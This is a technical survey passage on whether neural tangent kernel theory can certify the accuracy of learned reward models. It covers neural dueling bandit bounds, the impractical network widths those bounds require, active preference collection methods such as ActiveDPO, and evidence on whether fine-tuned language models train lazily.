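The bonus comes from the neural tangent kernel. For two answers, let z be the difference between the network's gradients at its initial weights, divided by √m, where m is the number of units in each hidden layer. Let V be the sum of zzᵀ over all past comparisons, plus λ/γ times the identity matrix. Here λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights near their initial values, and γ is again the lowest curvature of the logistic loss, 0.105 for rewards within ±1. The bonus is proportional to √(zᵀV⁻¹z), which is the linear theory's coverage coefficient with gradients as features.

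### The two terms of the bound

The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every round t and every pair of candidates in it:

|true gap − estimated gap| ≤ (β + B√(λ/γ) + 1) · √(zᵀV⁻¹z) + 2ε.

The first term is a confidence margin like a linear model's. Noise in people's choices enters through β = √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ))/γ. The effective dimension d̃ is log det(I + (γ/λ)H′), where H′ sums zzᵀ over all pairs of candidates in all T rounds. This dimension has the same role as the information gain in the kernel theorem for recorded choices. As before, B bounds the norm of the true reward.

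The second term is the linearisation error, the price of treating the network as linear in its weights:

ε = C · m^(−1/6) · √(log m) · D³ · (t/λ)^(4/3),

where D is the number of weight layers and C is an unspecified constant. Because of the sixth root, halving this error takes roughly 64 times as many units.

The margin alone can exceed the largest possible gap between two rewards. If there are 1,000 rounds with five candidates each, rewards lie within ±1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05, B = 2, and every z has length 1, then the effective dimension is at least 7.0 and the factor in front of the square root is at least 41. For a pair that differs in a direction no comparison has tested, the margin is 13, whereas guessing a gap of zero is never wrong by more than 2. If all 1,000 comparisons were of this one pair, the margin would fall to 1.3.

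### How the proof works

The proof first expresses the true reward as a linear function of the network's initial gradients. T rounds with J candidates each involve TJ inputs, and Verma and colleagues assume that the matrix of NTK similarities among them has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ above zero. If the network is also wide enough, a linear function of the initial gradients can match any TJ rewards exactly. Realisability therefore needs little more than these conditions, but the norm of the weights can be large. The regret theorem treats B, the bound on this norm, as a constant. Yet if two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and rewards of +1 and −1, B must be at least 10.4 in a network with one hidden layer.

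Next, the penalty limits how far training can move the weights. The network is initialised to give every input a score of zero, so each comparison starts with a loss of log 2. Training cannot end with a higher penalised loss than it started with, so after t comparisons the weights are at most 2√(t/(λm)) from their initial values. This limit shrinks as the network gets wider. An earlier result on wide networks then limits the difference between the network and its linear approximation to ε.

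From here the argument resembles the linear one. At the minimum of the training loss the slope is zero. In the expression for the slope, the proof replaces the network's current gradients and scores with their linearised versions. In a wide enough network, these replacements add at most the "+1" in the margin. The remaining term is the noise in people's choices, as in the linear proof. A concentration inequality limits it to √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)), and dividing by γ gives β. Unlike bounds for a fixed dataset, the inequality allows each comparison to depend on the results of earlier ones.

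Verma and colleagues use the bound to limit regret, here the best candidate's reward minus the average reward of the two answers shown. The selection rule ensures that the regret in each round is at most 1.5 times the margin for the chosen pair, plus 3ε. If c₀ is an upper limit on zᵀz, adding up the rounds gives

total regret ≤ 1.5 · (β + B√(λ/γ) + 1) · √(2c₀Td̃) + 1.

The average regret per round goes to zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T, which the paper assumes. This regret depends on the answers shown during data collection. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that it matters when a deployed system learns from its own users, because they have to read the answers. When a developer pays annotators, only the quality of the final model matters.

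### The width that the proof needs

The main text of the paper requires m to exceed a polynomial in the other quantities. The appendix gives the polynomial as four conditions:

- m ≥ C · T⁴J⁴D⁶ · log(T²J²D/δ) / λ₀⁴
- m/(log m)³ ≥ C · T⁸D²¹ / (γ³λ⁵)
- m/(log m)³ ≥ C · T¹⁴D²¹S⁶ / (γ³λ¹¹)
- m/(log m)³ ≥ C · T¹⁴D¹⁸ / λ⁸

S is the maximum slope of the logistic function, 1/4. The fourteenth power comes from the sixth root in ε. Each round's error is of order T^(4/3)/m^(1/6), and the errors over T rounds must add up to less than about 1. So m^(1/6) must exceed roughly T^(7/3), which means m must exceed roughly T^14.

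With T = 1,000, D = 2 and λ = 1, the last condition requires a width of 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ before constants and logarithms, and the third requires 4.4 × 10⁴⁷. Including (log m)³ raises the larger figure to about 8 × 10⁵³, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Before logarithms, the required width is 4 × 10¹⁹ for ten comparisons and 4 × 10⁷⁵ for 100,000, a realistic number for a reward model. A smaller C would reduce these widths, but it would have to be below 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ to allow a width of 10,000 with 1,000 comparisons.

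Raising λ lowers the required width quickly, because a stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to their initial values. But it also stops the network from fitting the data. The table continues the example above. Its third column shows the gap that the linearised network learns from 1,000 comparisons of one pair whose true gap is 2, if people's choices match the true probabilities.

| λ | Required width, before C and (log m)³ | Learned gap (true gap 2) | Margin for that pair | Bound on total regret |
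|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.98 | at least 1.3 | at least 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.31 | at least 2.2 | at least 12,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0004 | at least 2.0 | at least 13,500 |

Total regret over 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 2,000, so the regret bound is vacuous in every row. Increasing λ lowers d̃, but B√(λ/γ) rises as fast as √d̃ falls, so the bound levels off at a multiple of T. With λ = 1, the bound could drop below the trivial limit after about 24,000 rounds at the earliest, when the required width would be about 10⁶⁷.

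The first condition does not contain λ, so it sets a floor that is the same for every λ. The last row uses the largest possible λ₀, which is 1.5 for one hidden layer. A single pair of inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 lowers λ₀ to 0.037 or less and raises the floor to at least 4 × 10²³. Answers to the same prompt commonly include near-duplicates, like the two proofs that differ in one sign.

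These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A network of ordinary width may still behave almost linearly, but only measurements can show whether it does, because the theorem does not cover networks of that width.

### What the bound would certify for a reward model

In an appendix on language models, Verma and colleagues propose the bound as a principled measure of a learned reward model's accuracy. They have in mind a network whose input is a pretrained language model's embedding of a prompt and answer. The proof does not use the selection rule, so the bound would also apply to comparisons that a developer collected in another way.

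The guarantee covers only the TJ candidates that appeared during data collection, but an optimised policy produces new ones. Including every possible answer as a candidate would raise J to 10¹⁰⁰ for the 20-token answers considered earlier, and add a factor of 10⁴⁰⁰ to the first width condition. The theorem also assumes that training penalises distance from the initial weights and that the network initially gives every answer a score of zero. A reward model made by fine-tuning all the layers of a pretrained transformer has a different architecture and starting point.

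### The algorithm in the experiments

The algorithm that Verma and colleagues tested differs from the one they analysed in almost every part.

| Part | In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | more than 10⁴⁷ (1,000 rounds, λ = 1) | 50 |
| Gradients in the bonus | at the initial weights | at the current weights, recomputed every round |
| Penalty | on the distance from the initial weights | on the size of the weights |
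| Factor on the bonus | a formula, at least 13 in the example above | 1.0 |
| Training | to an exact stationary point | 50 gradient steps, once every 20 rounds |
| Rewards | within ±1 | 10(x·θ)² or cos(3x·θ) |

In the main experiments, the inputs x have five dimensions, with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and θ is a hidden vector drawn the same way. The first reward violates the assumption about the range. If each entry of θ has an absolute value of 0.5, this reward runs from 0 to 62.5, and 1/γ is about 10²⁷. The network has two hidden layers, so D = 3. With a width of 50, 1,000 rounds and λ = 1, the formula for ε gives a linearisation term of about 560,000 times C.

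Over 20 repetitions, both neural methods had lower regret than three linear baselines on both rewards. Verma and colleagues tuned the bonus factor for the linear methods and then used the same value for the neural ones, so tuning did not favour the networks. But the linear methods could not fit either reward. Both rewards are the same for x and −x, and the inputs are symmetric around zero, so a weighted sum of the entries of x has no correlation with the reward. The result shows that the task needs a nonlinear model, but not that the NTK bonus helps, because no baseline combined the same network with a simpler way of choosing comparisons.

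In a further test, ChatGPT wrote 50 answers to each prompt. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards and simulated the human choices, and the learner received only sentence embeddings. The version with the upper confidence bound selected answers with the highest average reward, ahead of linear methods and random choice. This test and the synthetic experiments measured the rewards of the selected answers, but did not compare the error in the reward gaps with the bound.

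### From the theorem to language models

Asking people for comparisons is expensive, so several groups have used confidence bounds to choose which prompts and answers to show them. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, began with a fixed kernel. Their method uses kernel ridge regression to estimate the probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen one. It then picks the prompt for which the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best achievable value differ most. Given a known limit B on the RKHS norms of both the reward and this probability, they prove that the final policy's regret on the worst prompt is of order

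(B + Φ · √(log(1/δ))) / √T,

where Φ is the information gain. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, Φ is of order (log T)^(d+1) for inputs with d dimensions. The ratio of this quantity to √T rises until log T reaches 2(d + 1). With two dimensions, as in their synthetic tests, it starts to fall after about 400 comparisons. With 4,096 dimensions it starts to fall after about 10³⁵⁵⁹. In the synthetic tests, which used 500 comparisons for each of ten random rewards, the method had lower regret than two simpler selection rules.

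For language models, Mehta and colleagues replaced the kernel's uncertainty estimates with dropout, switching off random units and measuring how much the model's output varied from one run to the next. They explain that uncertainty estimates for sequence models are more limited than those for kernels, especially given the memory that training takes. They also replaced the random opponent with an answer from the reference policy, because people can easily tell a random string of tokens from language. The theorem covers neither change. They used the resulting method to choose data for direct preference optimisation (DPO) with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. They report gains of over 13% relative to baselines, but describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few repetitions.

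Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, return to the NTK and let the algorithm choose prompts as well as answers. They bound the final policy's regret on the worst prompt by a term of order √(d̃/T), reusing the earlier confidence bound and its width conditions. The new step in the proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to grow with T, so the comparisons must cover every direction in the space of gradients. That space has one dimension per weight, and the width conditions require more than T¹⁴ weights, but T comparisons can cover at most T directions. Counting only the directions spanned by a fixed list of answers could avoid this conflict, but T would then have to be at least about as large as the list. The experiments are again synthetic, with networks of width 50, but unlike the earlier ones they include baselines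 that combine a neural network with other selection rules. The new method had lower average regret than all of these baselines on three reward functions, and a smaller worst-case gap on two of the three. The paper leaves language models to future work.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) took that step. DPO defines an implicit reward, β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β is the weight on the KL penalty in the training objective. ActiveDPO computes the gradients of this reward at the current weights and sends people the pair of answers with the largest √(zᵀV⁻¹z). It adds each selected pair to V so that the next one points in a new direction. Full gradients would be too large to store, so it uses only the gradients of the small matrices that LoRA adds and trains, and projects these at random onto 8,192 dimensions.

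This rule depends on much less of the theory than a certificate does. The margin is √(zᵀV⁻¹z) times a factor common to all pairs, so the factor does not affect which pair comes first. B and γ therefore need not be known accurately, and a margin a million times too wide gives the same ranking as a tight one. The ranking does not depend on the linearisation error either, although nothing then guarantees that it reflects the network's real errors.

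In an appendix, Lin and colleagues defend applying the theory to transformers. They cite a proof that a transformer's NTK stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Their argument also needs the trained network's predictions to follow the Gaussian process defined by this kernel. There is no general proof of this for transformers, which they name as the main theoretical gap. They argue that experiments, including those of Malladi and colleagues, support this assumption, as does their own method's performance.

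The last argument is weak, since a rule that favours pairs unlike those already labelled could work well simply because varied data help, whether or not the bound holds. Lin and colleagues also had to change the formula to get their best results. Longer texts produce smaller gradients, so the original rule favours short answers, and they rescale every gradient to length 1 before applying it. This improved results on WebGPT, a dataset of long-form answers, but made little difference on a dataset of summaries. The length of z is part of the theorem's margin, so the rescaled rule no longer ranks pairs by the quantity in the theorem. Lin and colleagues also train with the ordinary DPO loss, without the penalty that the proof needs.

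The *ActiveDPO* experiments measured gains in efficiency. In each round, the method chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs for labelling. With Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, the resulting policies generally earned higher average rewards than policies trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier methods. One of those methods is based on a theory of linear rewards. The other is a heuristic, and it did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues note that the differences between selection methods tend to shrink for larger models. A single reward model for each dataset both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the scores measure how quickly a policy learned to satisfy that reward model.

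Liu and colleagues reached a similar practical result without a bound for the system they ran. They state a Thompson-sampling algorithm for language models, call it "intractable", and approximate it with an agent whose reward model estimates its own uncertainty. At sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, the agent needed fewer comparisons than two other active methods to reach the same win rate. The model that supplied the labels was also used to judge the win rate.

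## Do fine-tuned language models behave like kernels?

The width conditions for neural dueling bandits apply to networks that start from random weights and learn everything from the comparisons, but a reward model starts from a language model that already represents grammar, topic and tone. Fine-tuning may therefore move the weights so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation, even at ordinary width. In that case, the empirical NTK, computed from the pretrained network's gradients, would describe the trained model, and kernel guarantees would apply at least approximately.

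Experiments support treating fine-tuned language models as kernels on easy tasks with little data, but less so on tasks that involve comparing two texts. Some of the evidence comes from training with an added penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. Those results show that a developer can make training lazy, but not that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy.

### Kernel regression against fine-tuning

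Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, replaced fine-tuning with kernel regression on the empirical NTK. Malladi and colleagues report that its accuracy was within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks. They then ran the comparison on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They gave each method the same 16 or 64 labelled examples per class and repeated everything with five random samples.

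They also turned each task into a missing-word problem. For sentiment, they added a prompt such as "It was ___" after the review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six of the tasks, where fine-tuning used plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
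|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment (MR) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| Implies, contradicts or neither (MNLI) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Implies, contradicts or neither (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, where solving a task means reaching at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance. The exceptions matter for reward models, which score an answer in relation to a prompt. On five of the six tasks with sentence pairs, the kernel fell further behind fine-tuning when the number of examples per class rose from 16 to 64. Reward models train on thousands of comparisons or more, whereas the largest training set in this table has 384 examples.

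Similar accuracy also doesn't show that two models compute similar functions. With error rates of 10.3% and 10.8% on SST-2, the two methods could disagree on up to 21% of the sentences. Malladi and colleagues therefore tested the two conditions for kernel behaviour directly, and fine-tuning met them on 8 of the 12 tasks. But their thresholds were loose. The linear approximation had to achieve only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2, so a typical entry could almost triple. They acknowledge choosing the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying data.

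Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with one. Malladi and colleagues attribute several of the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and joining two sentences with "Maybe" for the neutral class in MNLI and SNLI produced ungrammatical text.

The explanation is a theorem about very wide pretrained networks. It assumes that, before fine-tuning, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output goes to zero on every example as the width grows. Under this assumption, a wide enough pretrained model must already solve the task, so fine-tuning has little to change.

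Malladi and colleagues note that a model with a randomly initialised output layer cannot meet this condition, and a standard reward model has such a layer. If the new reward head gives both answers about the same score, the slope is about −0.5 for every comparison at any width. A developer could avoid the new head by reading the reward from the model's probability of a word such as "good", but disagreement among people would still break the condition. If 73 people in 100 prefer the first answer, the slope under the true reward is −0.27 when the person chose the first answer and −0.73 when they chose the second. Reward models may still train lazily, since the condition is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, but this theorem is no reason to expect it.

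### Adam and LoRA

The NTK describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Early in training, Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount, with the direction set by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that the corresponding similarity is ∇f(z) · sign(∇f(z′)). This is not symmetric in z and z′, so it is not an inner product of feature vectors and does not define an RKHS norm, which leaves a bound of the form B · s(z) without a direct meaning. Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients. It had similar accuracy on most tasks, but their derivation does not justify it.

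LoRA fits the kernel view better. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. One starts at random values and the other at zero, so at first only the matrix that starts at zero has a nonzero gradient. That gradient is a random projection of the full gradient with respect to W. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA has nearly the same NTK as full fine-tuning when its rank is large enough.

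At a typical LoRA rank of 8, the random error in the similarity of two gradients of length 1 can have a standard deviation as high as √(2/8) = 0.5 for one layer, though errors from different layers partly cancel. The theorem shows that LoRA inherits kernel behaviour if full fine-tuning has it, but it does not imply that LoRA makes training lazy. Malladi and colleagues regard the theorem as meaningful only when the task has a suitable prompt.

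### Measurements on an 8-billion-parameter model

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, provide evidence from a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B. The paper is mainly about saving memory by backpropagating through only some of the tokens in each text. Because they use NTK theory to choose the tokens, they checked whether fine-tuning was lazy, without adding a penalty to make it so.

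Kowsher and Chen first measured how far the weights moved during fine-tuning on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The average change was below 1.1% of the original size for every type of weight matrix, even with full fine-tuning. But small changes can compound across layers. In a toy network that multiplies 32 weights together, raising each weight by 1.1% increases the output by 42% and nearly doubles the NTK. Kowsher and Chen acknowledge that small weight changes are only indirect evidence and treat the kernel measurements as the more direct test.

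One test of fine-tuned language models used two tables of similarities among held-out texts, one from before training and one from after, and computed the cosine similarity between them. The kernel appears to be the inner product of hidden states, so the test covers the features a reward head would use but not the full gradient kernel. On BoolQ, the cosine was above 0.95 at all four depths and five token positions, with a median of 0.98. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. Nearly all the change came in the first of four epochs.

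Values this close to 1 still leave room for important changes. If training lowered the similarity between the two proofs that differ in one sign from 0.99 to 0.5, the cosine between the similarity tables before and after training would still be 0.95. But the norm needed to score the proofs +1 and −1 would fall from 14.1 to 2.0, and the ridge predictions would grow from ±0.09 to ±0.83. Even a cosine of 0.98 would allow the similarity to drop to about 0.65. The cosine mostly reflects what all the texts have in common, while a reward model often has to judge small differences between similar answers.

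Kowsher and Chen conclude that their measurements support a local linear approximation but do not establish exact laziness. They use the NTK to predict which design will work, not to describe training exactly. A certificate needs a closer match between the kernel and the model than a design rule does, because an error in the kernel directly affects the claimed error in the reward.

### Making training lazy with a penalty

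The other option is to change the training so that the kernel description fits better. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the loss, (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖², based on the squared distance between the weights and their pretrained values. They switch the penalty off whenever it would work against reducing the error. The proof for neural dueling bandits needed a penalty of the same kind.

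This table shows results for RoBERTa-base fine-tuned with LoRA on sentiment classification (SST-2) and on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). The gap is the size of the difference between the fine-tuned network's outputs and those of its linearised counterpart.

| λ | Weight movement, SST-2 | Gap, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | Gap, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 1.47 | 79.7% |
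| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% | 1.32 | 80.2% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% | 1.39 | 80.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 1.06 | 74.6% |

The penalty consistently kept the weights closer to their starting values, but its effect on linearity was less consistent. On SST-2, values of λ from 0.1 to 2 made the gap larger than it was with no penalty, even though the weights moved much less. With λ = 10, the gap was 18% smaller on SST-2 and 24% smaller on CoLA, with almost no loss of accuracy. With λ = 50, the gap was smaller still, but accuracy on CoLA fell by 5 points.

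The remaining differences were fairly large. On SST-2, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.43 with λ = 10. A divergence of about 0.54 would result, for example, if one model gave a class a probability of 95% and the other gave it 48%.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap for squared loss and gradient descent. One part of the bound comes from the network's curvature and shrinks as λ grows. The other part grows with λ because the proof compares a penalised network with a linear model trained without a penalty. Under the proof's conditions, neither model's training error can rise, so their outputs cannot differ by more than twice the initial error. With a strong penalty, the bound exceeds this maximum after a training time of about 1/L², where L limits how fast the outputs on the training set can change with the weights.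 By then, the linear model has removed at most 86% of its error in any direction, so the theorem is informative only about early training.

In an appendix, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state that their linearity analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. They believe ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes contain a similar penalty implicitly, but leave this to future work. A developer could train a reward model with the penalty, accepting slightly lower accuracy in return for a model that kernel theory describes better. But the true reward would then need a moderate norm under the pretrained kernel, and some rewards require the features to change.

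### A proof for pretrained transformers

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, try to prove that fine-tuning without a penalty is lazy. They consider a transformer that learns numerical scores with squared loss and stops training before it fits the noise. If the network is wide enough and the difference between the pretrained function and the target lies in the kernel's function space, the average squared error is of order 1/√N for N examples. A second theorem gives the same rate for a network with a new, randomly initialised linear head, the case that Malladi and colleagues' theorem excludes.

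The proof is weakest in how it treats pretraining. It shows that the pretrained weights lie within a distance of order 1/√n of their random starting values, where n is the width, and then extends the kernel results from the random network to the pretrained one. This in effect treats pretraining as lazy too, so the kernel after pretraining would be nearly the same as an untrained network's, and pretraining would not have improved the features. But researchers usually expect fine-tuning to be lazy because pretraining has already produced good features. The proof also divides attention scores by the dimension of the attention head, while ordinary transformers divide by its square root.

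Their experiments with GPT-Neo-1.3B test a consequence of the theory, not laziness itself. For each task, they computed the empirical NTK on 100 examples and estimated how fast its eigenvalues fall. If the k-th eigenvalue falls like k^(−2β), the theory predicts an error of order N^(−2β/(2β+1)), so tasks with a larger β should need less data. The predicted order held among three regression tasks and among three classification tasks.

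However, the estimates of β were all between 0.51 and 0.62. By the formula, halving the error takes 3.95 times as much data at the lower value and 3.50 times as much at the higher one. That difference is probably too small to explain why sentiment in Amazon reviews was nearly solved with fewer than 500 examples while RTE improved slowly and ended with the lowest accuracy, and RTE may just be a harder task.

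### Why the reward head matters

A new reward head affects the kernel itself. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, split the NTK into a part from the head and a part from the rest of the network. For a score v · h(z), where h(z) is the last hidden layer and v the head's weights, the kernel is

K(z, z′) = h(z) · h(z′) + (Jᵀv) · (J′ᵀv),

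apart from a constant for the bias. J and J′ contain the derivatives of h(z) and h(z′) with respect to the other weights. The first part is the kernel of a network with frozen features, and the second grows with the square of the head's length. If v starts at zero, the second part is missing at first and appears as the head learns. The kernel then changes shape even if the hidden features barely move, so the NTK at the very start is a poor description of the whole run.

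Training the head alone first reduces this problem. To raise a score by 1 through the features, training must move h(z) by at least 1/‖v‖, which is 10 for a head of length 0.1 and 1 for a head of length 1. The features therefore need to move less when the head is longer, and a head that already predicts well leaves less error to correct. Tomihari and Sato found that the head grew more when trained alone than during full fine-tuning. A longer head can also make the predicted probabilities too extreme, which they correct by dividing the scores by a constant. For a reward model, this correction would rescale the rewards and so change the policy that the exponential formula gives.

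### Predicting test error without knowing the norm

If kernel regression does describe the trained model, a developer can estimate its test error without knowing B, the norm of the true reward. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt used a classical estimate called generalised cross-validation and found that it predicted the test error of kernel regression with empirical NTKs well. For ridge regression, the estimate is

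training error / (average of λ/(λ + λᵢ))²,

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table K of similarities. The denominator corrects for how closely the kernel can fit its own training labels. If the mean squared training error is 0.04 and the average is 0.4, the predicted test error is 0.25.

This is much more informative than the bound that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues derive from the largest and smallest eigenvalues. They bound the training error, and the upper limit depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which was almost always close to zero in their experiments. With their ridge parameter of 10⁻⁴ and a smallest eigenvalue of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, the largest of the five they list for one layer, the upper limit is 96% of the error from always predicting zero.

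Generalised cross-validation provides limited support for a reward model. Its error estimate comes with no stated probability of being right. It applies to squared error, whereas reward models trained on comparisons use a logistic loss. It also estimates only the kernel model's average error on new data from the training distribution, so it does not account for differences between the network and the kernel model, or for the answers that an optimised policy tends to produce.

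### A test for reward models

None of these experiments trained a reward model on human comparisons. Theories of reward learning often assume the features are fixed, so the question doesn't arise. For example, *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) suggests taking the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed.

A direct test would begin with a pretrained model and a head trained on frozen features. From this common starting point, a developer would fit three models to the same comparisons:

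- the full network, trained with the usual settings and no added penalty
- its linear approximation, which uses the gradients at the starting point as fixed features
- the head alone, to show whether the gradient features add anything to the last hidden layer

The linear approximation should use the same Bradley-Terry loss as the network, and its features for each comparison should be the difference between the two answers' gradients. For 100,000 comparisons, the full table of similarities between them has 10¹⁰ entries and takes 40 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry. Storing 8,192 random projections (the number *ActiveDPO* used) of each gradient difference instead would take 3.3 gigabytes.

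The developer should first compare the models on held-out pairs. Accuracy alone is too coarse, so the comparison should include the reward gaps, and especially how much each gap changed from the common starting point, because the shared starting scores could make two very different updates look alike. Training the full network several times with the data in different orders would show how much disagreement to expect between networks, and the linear model's disagreement with the full network should be close to that level. A fourth model, trained with the penalty of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, would show how much laziness the developer can induce and with what drawbacks.

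The second comparison would use answers selected for high reward. For each prompt, the reference policy would generate up to 256 answers. The full network and the linear model would each select the answer it scores highest out of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and both would score all the selected answers. People would judge the quality of each selected answer without knowing which model had selected it. The developer could then check whether the two models still agree on the answers that one of them scores highest, and whether the kernel's error bars cover the difference between their scores.

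### Why selected answers can differ

Suppose the network and its linear approximation give the same score to 255 out of 256 answers from the reference policy, but the network scores the remaining one 1.6 points higher. The root-mean-square difference is only 0.1. Fewer than 0.8% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the two models' accuracy on held-out pairs can differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. But among 256 answers drawn for a prompt, there is a 63% chance of at least one such answer, and it will be selected if the extra 1.6 points are enough for the network to rank it first.

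This is nearly the worst case for best-of-N. Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by at most N, so the root-mean-square difference can grow by at most a factor of √N, from 0.1 to 1.6 for N = 256. Training a policy against the reward can raise the probability of rare answers much further. A held-out test would need about 400 pairs to include three of the answers on which the models disagree, whereas selection favors high-scoring answers.

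The two models can also agree on selected answers and both be wrong. A kernel can help here by predicting which of two goals a network will learn when both fit the data. Suppose that in every training comparison the better answer was both correct and confident, and the worse one was neither. Let c and t be +1 or −1 for confidence and correctness, and let the pretrained kernel represent confidence three times as strongly, so that k(z, z′) = 9cc′ + tt′. The smallest-norm reward that gives the better answers +1 and the worse ones −1 is

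r̂ = 0.9c + 0.1t.

It ranks every training pair correctly, but it scores a confident wrong answer 0.8 and a hesitant correct answer −0.8. A developer could compute these scores before training the full network and collect comparisons between confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones. The prediction holds for the network only if the 9-to-1 ratio stays the same during training, and feature learning can raise or lower it.

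## Rewards that fixed features learn slowly

On some rewards, a network can do well only by leaving the lazy regime. Suppose the reward depends on a single hidden direction of the input. A kernel that treats all directions alike may need trillions of examples, whereas a network that can adapt its features to that direction needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the input dimension. Higuchi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for reward models and extend it to the value of the final policy. They and others who analyse deep reward models drop the assumption of fixed features, but their replacement assumptions do not hold for deployed reward models either.

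### How many examples a kernel needs

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies rotation-invariant kernels, for which the similarity of two inputs of equal length depends only on the angle between them. The NTK of a very wide, fully connected network with random Gaussian weights is such a kernel, whatever the network's depth. The paper proves that when inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions and there are fewer than about d^ℓ examples, no predictor of the form Σ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ) can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ − 1. This holds for every choice of the weights αᵢ, so a different loss or a reweighting of the examples would not help, and it holds even when the labels contain no noise.

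A rough calculation explains the number of examples needed. On the sphere there are about M = d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k, and a rotation-invariant kernel gives them all the same importance. The simplest kernel estimator uses the labels themselves as the weights αᵢ. With this estimator, each example adds about 1/M of the true value to the degree-k part of a prediction, plus a random fluctuation of about 1/√M. After n examples, the contributions from the true value add up to a signal of n/M and the fluctuations to √(n/M), so the signal is larger only once n exceeds M.

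With d = 4,096, d^k is about 17 million for k = 2 and 3 × 10¹⁴ for k = 4. Dividing by k! lowers these figures to 8.4 million and 1.2 × 10¹³. Even a simple reward can be slow to learn. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one coordinate, and someone who knew which one could fit it from a few examples. But a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d³ examples, or 69 billion, to beat a constant prediction.

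The RKHS norm also grows quickly with the reward's degree. If k(z, z) = 1, a degree-k reward with a root-mean-square size of 1 has a norm of at least √M, which is 2,900 for k = 2 and 3.4 million for k = 4. The guarantee B · s(z) still holds for such a reward, but for k = 4 it is informative only where s(z) is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) identifies a limit that remains even with unlimited data. It applies to models that draw their features at random and then train only the weights on those features. For such a model to approximate a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w · x + b), with a mean squared error of at most 1/50 on Gaussian inputs, it needs a number of features times largest weight that grows exponentially with d. With a moderate number of features, the weights must be enormous, and so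 must the norm B. Gradient-based training of an actual neuron, however, learns this target easily.

These results concern features that do not depend on the target, but pretraining may already have found the relevant directions. A kernel that has the true reward as one of its features can learn it from very few examples. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random features would do much better if placed in the few directions that matter. If pretraining had narrowed 4,096 directions to 20 that include the right one, d⁴ would fall from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 160,000.

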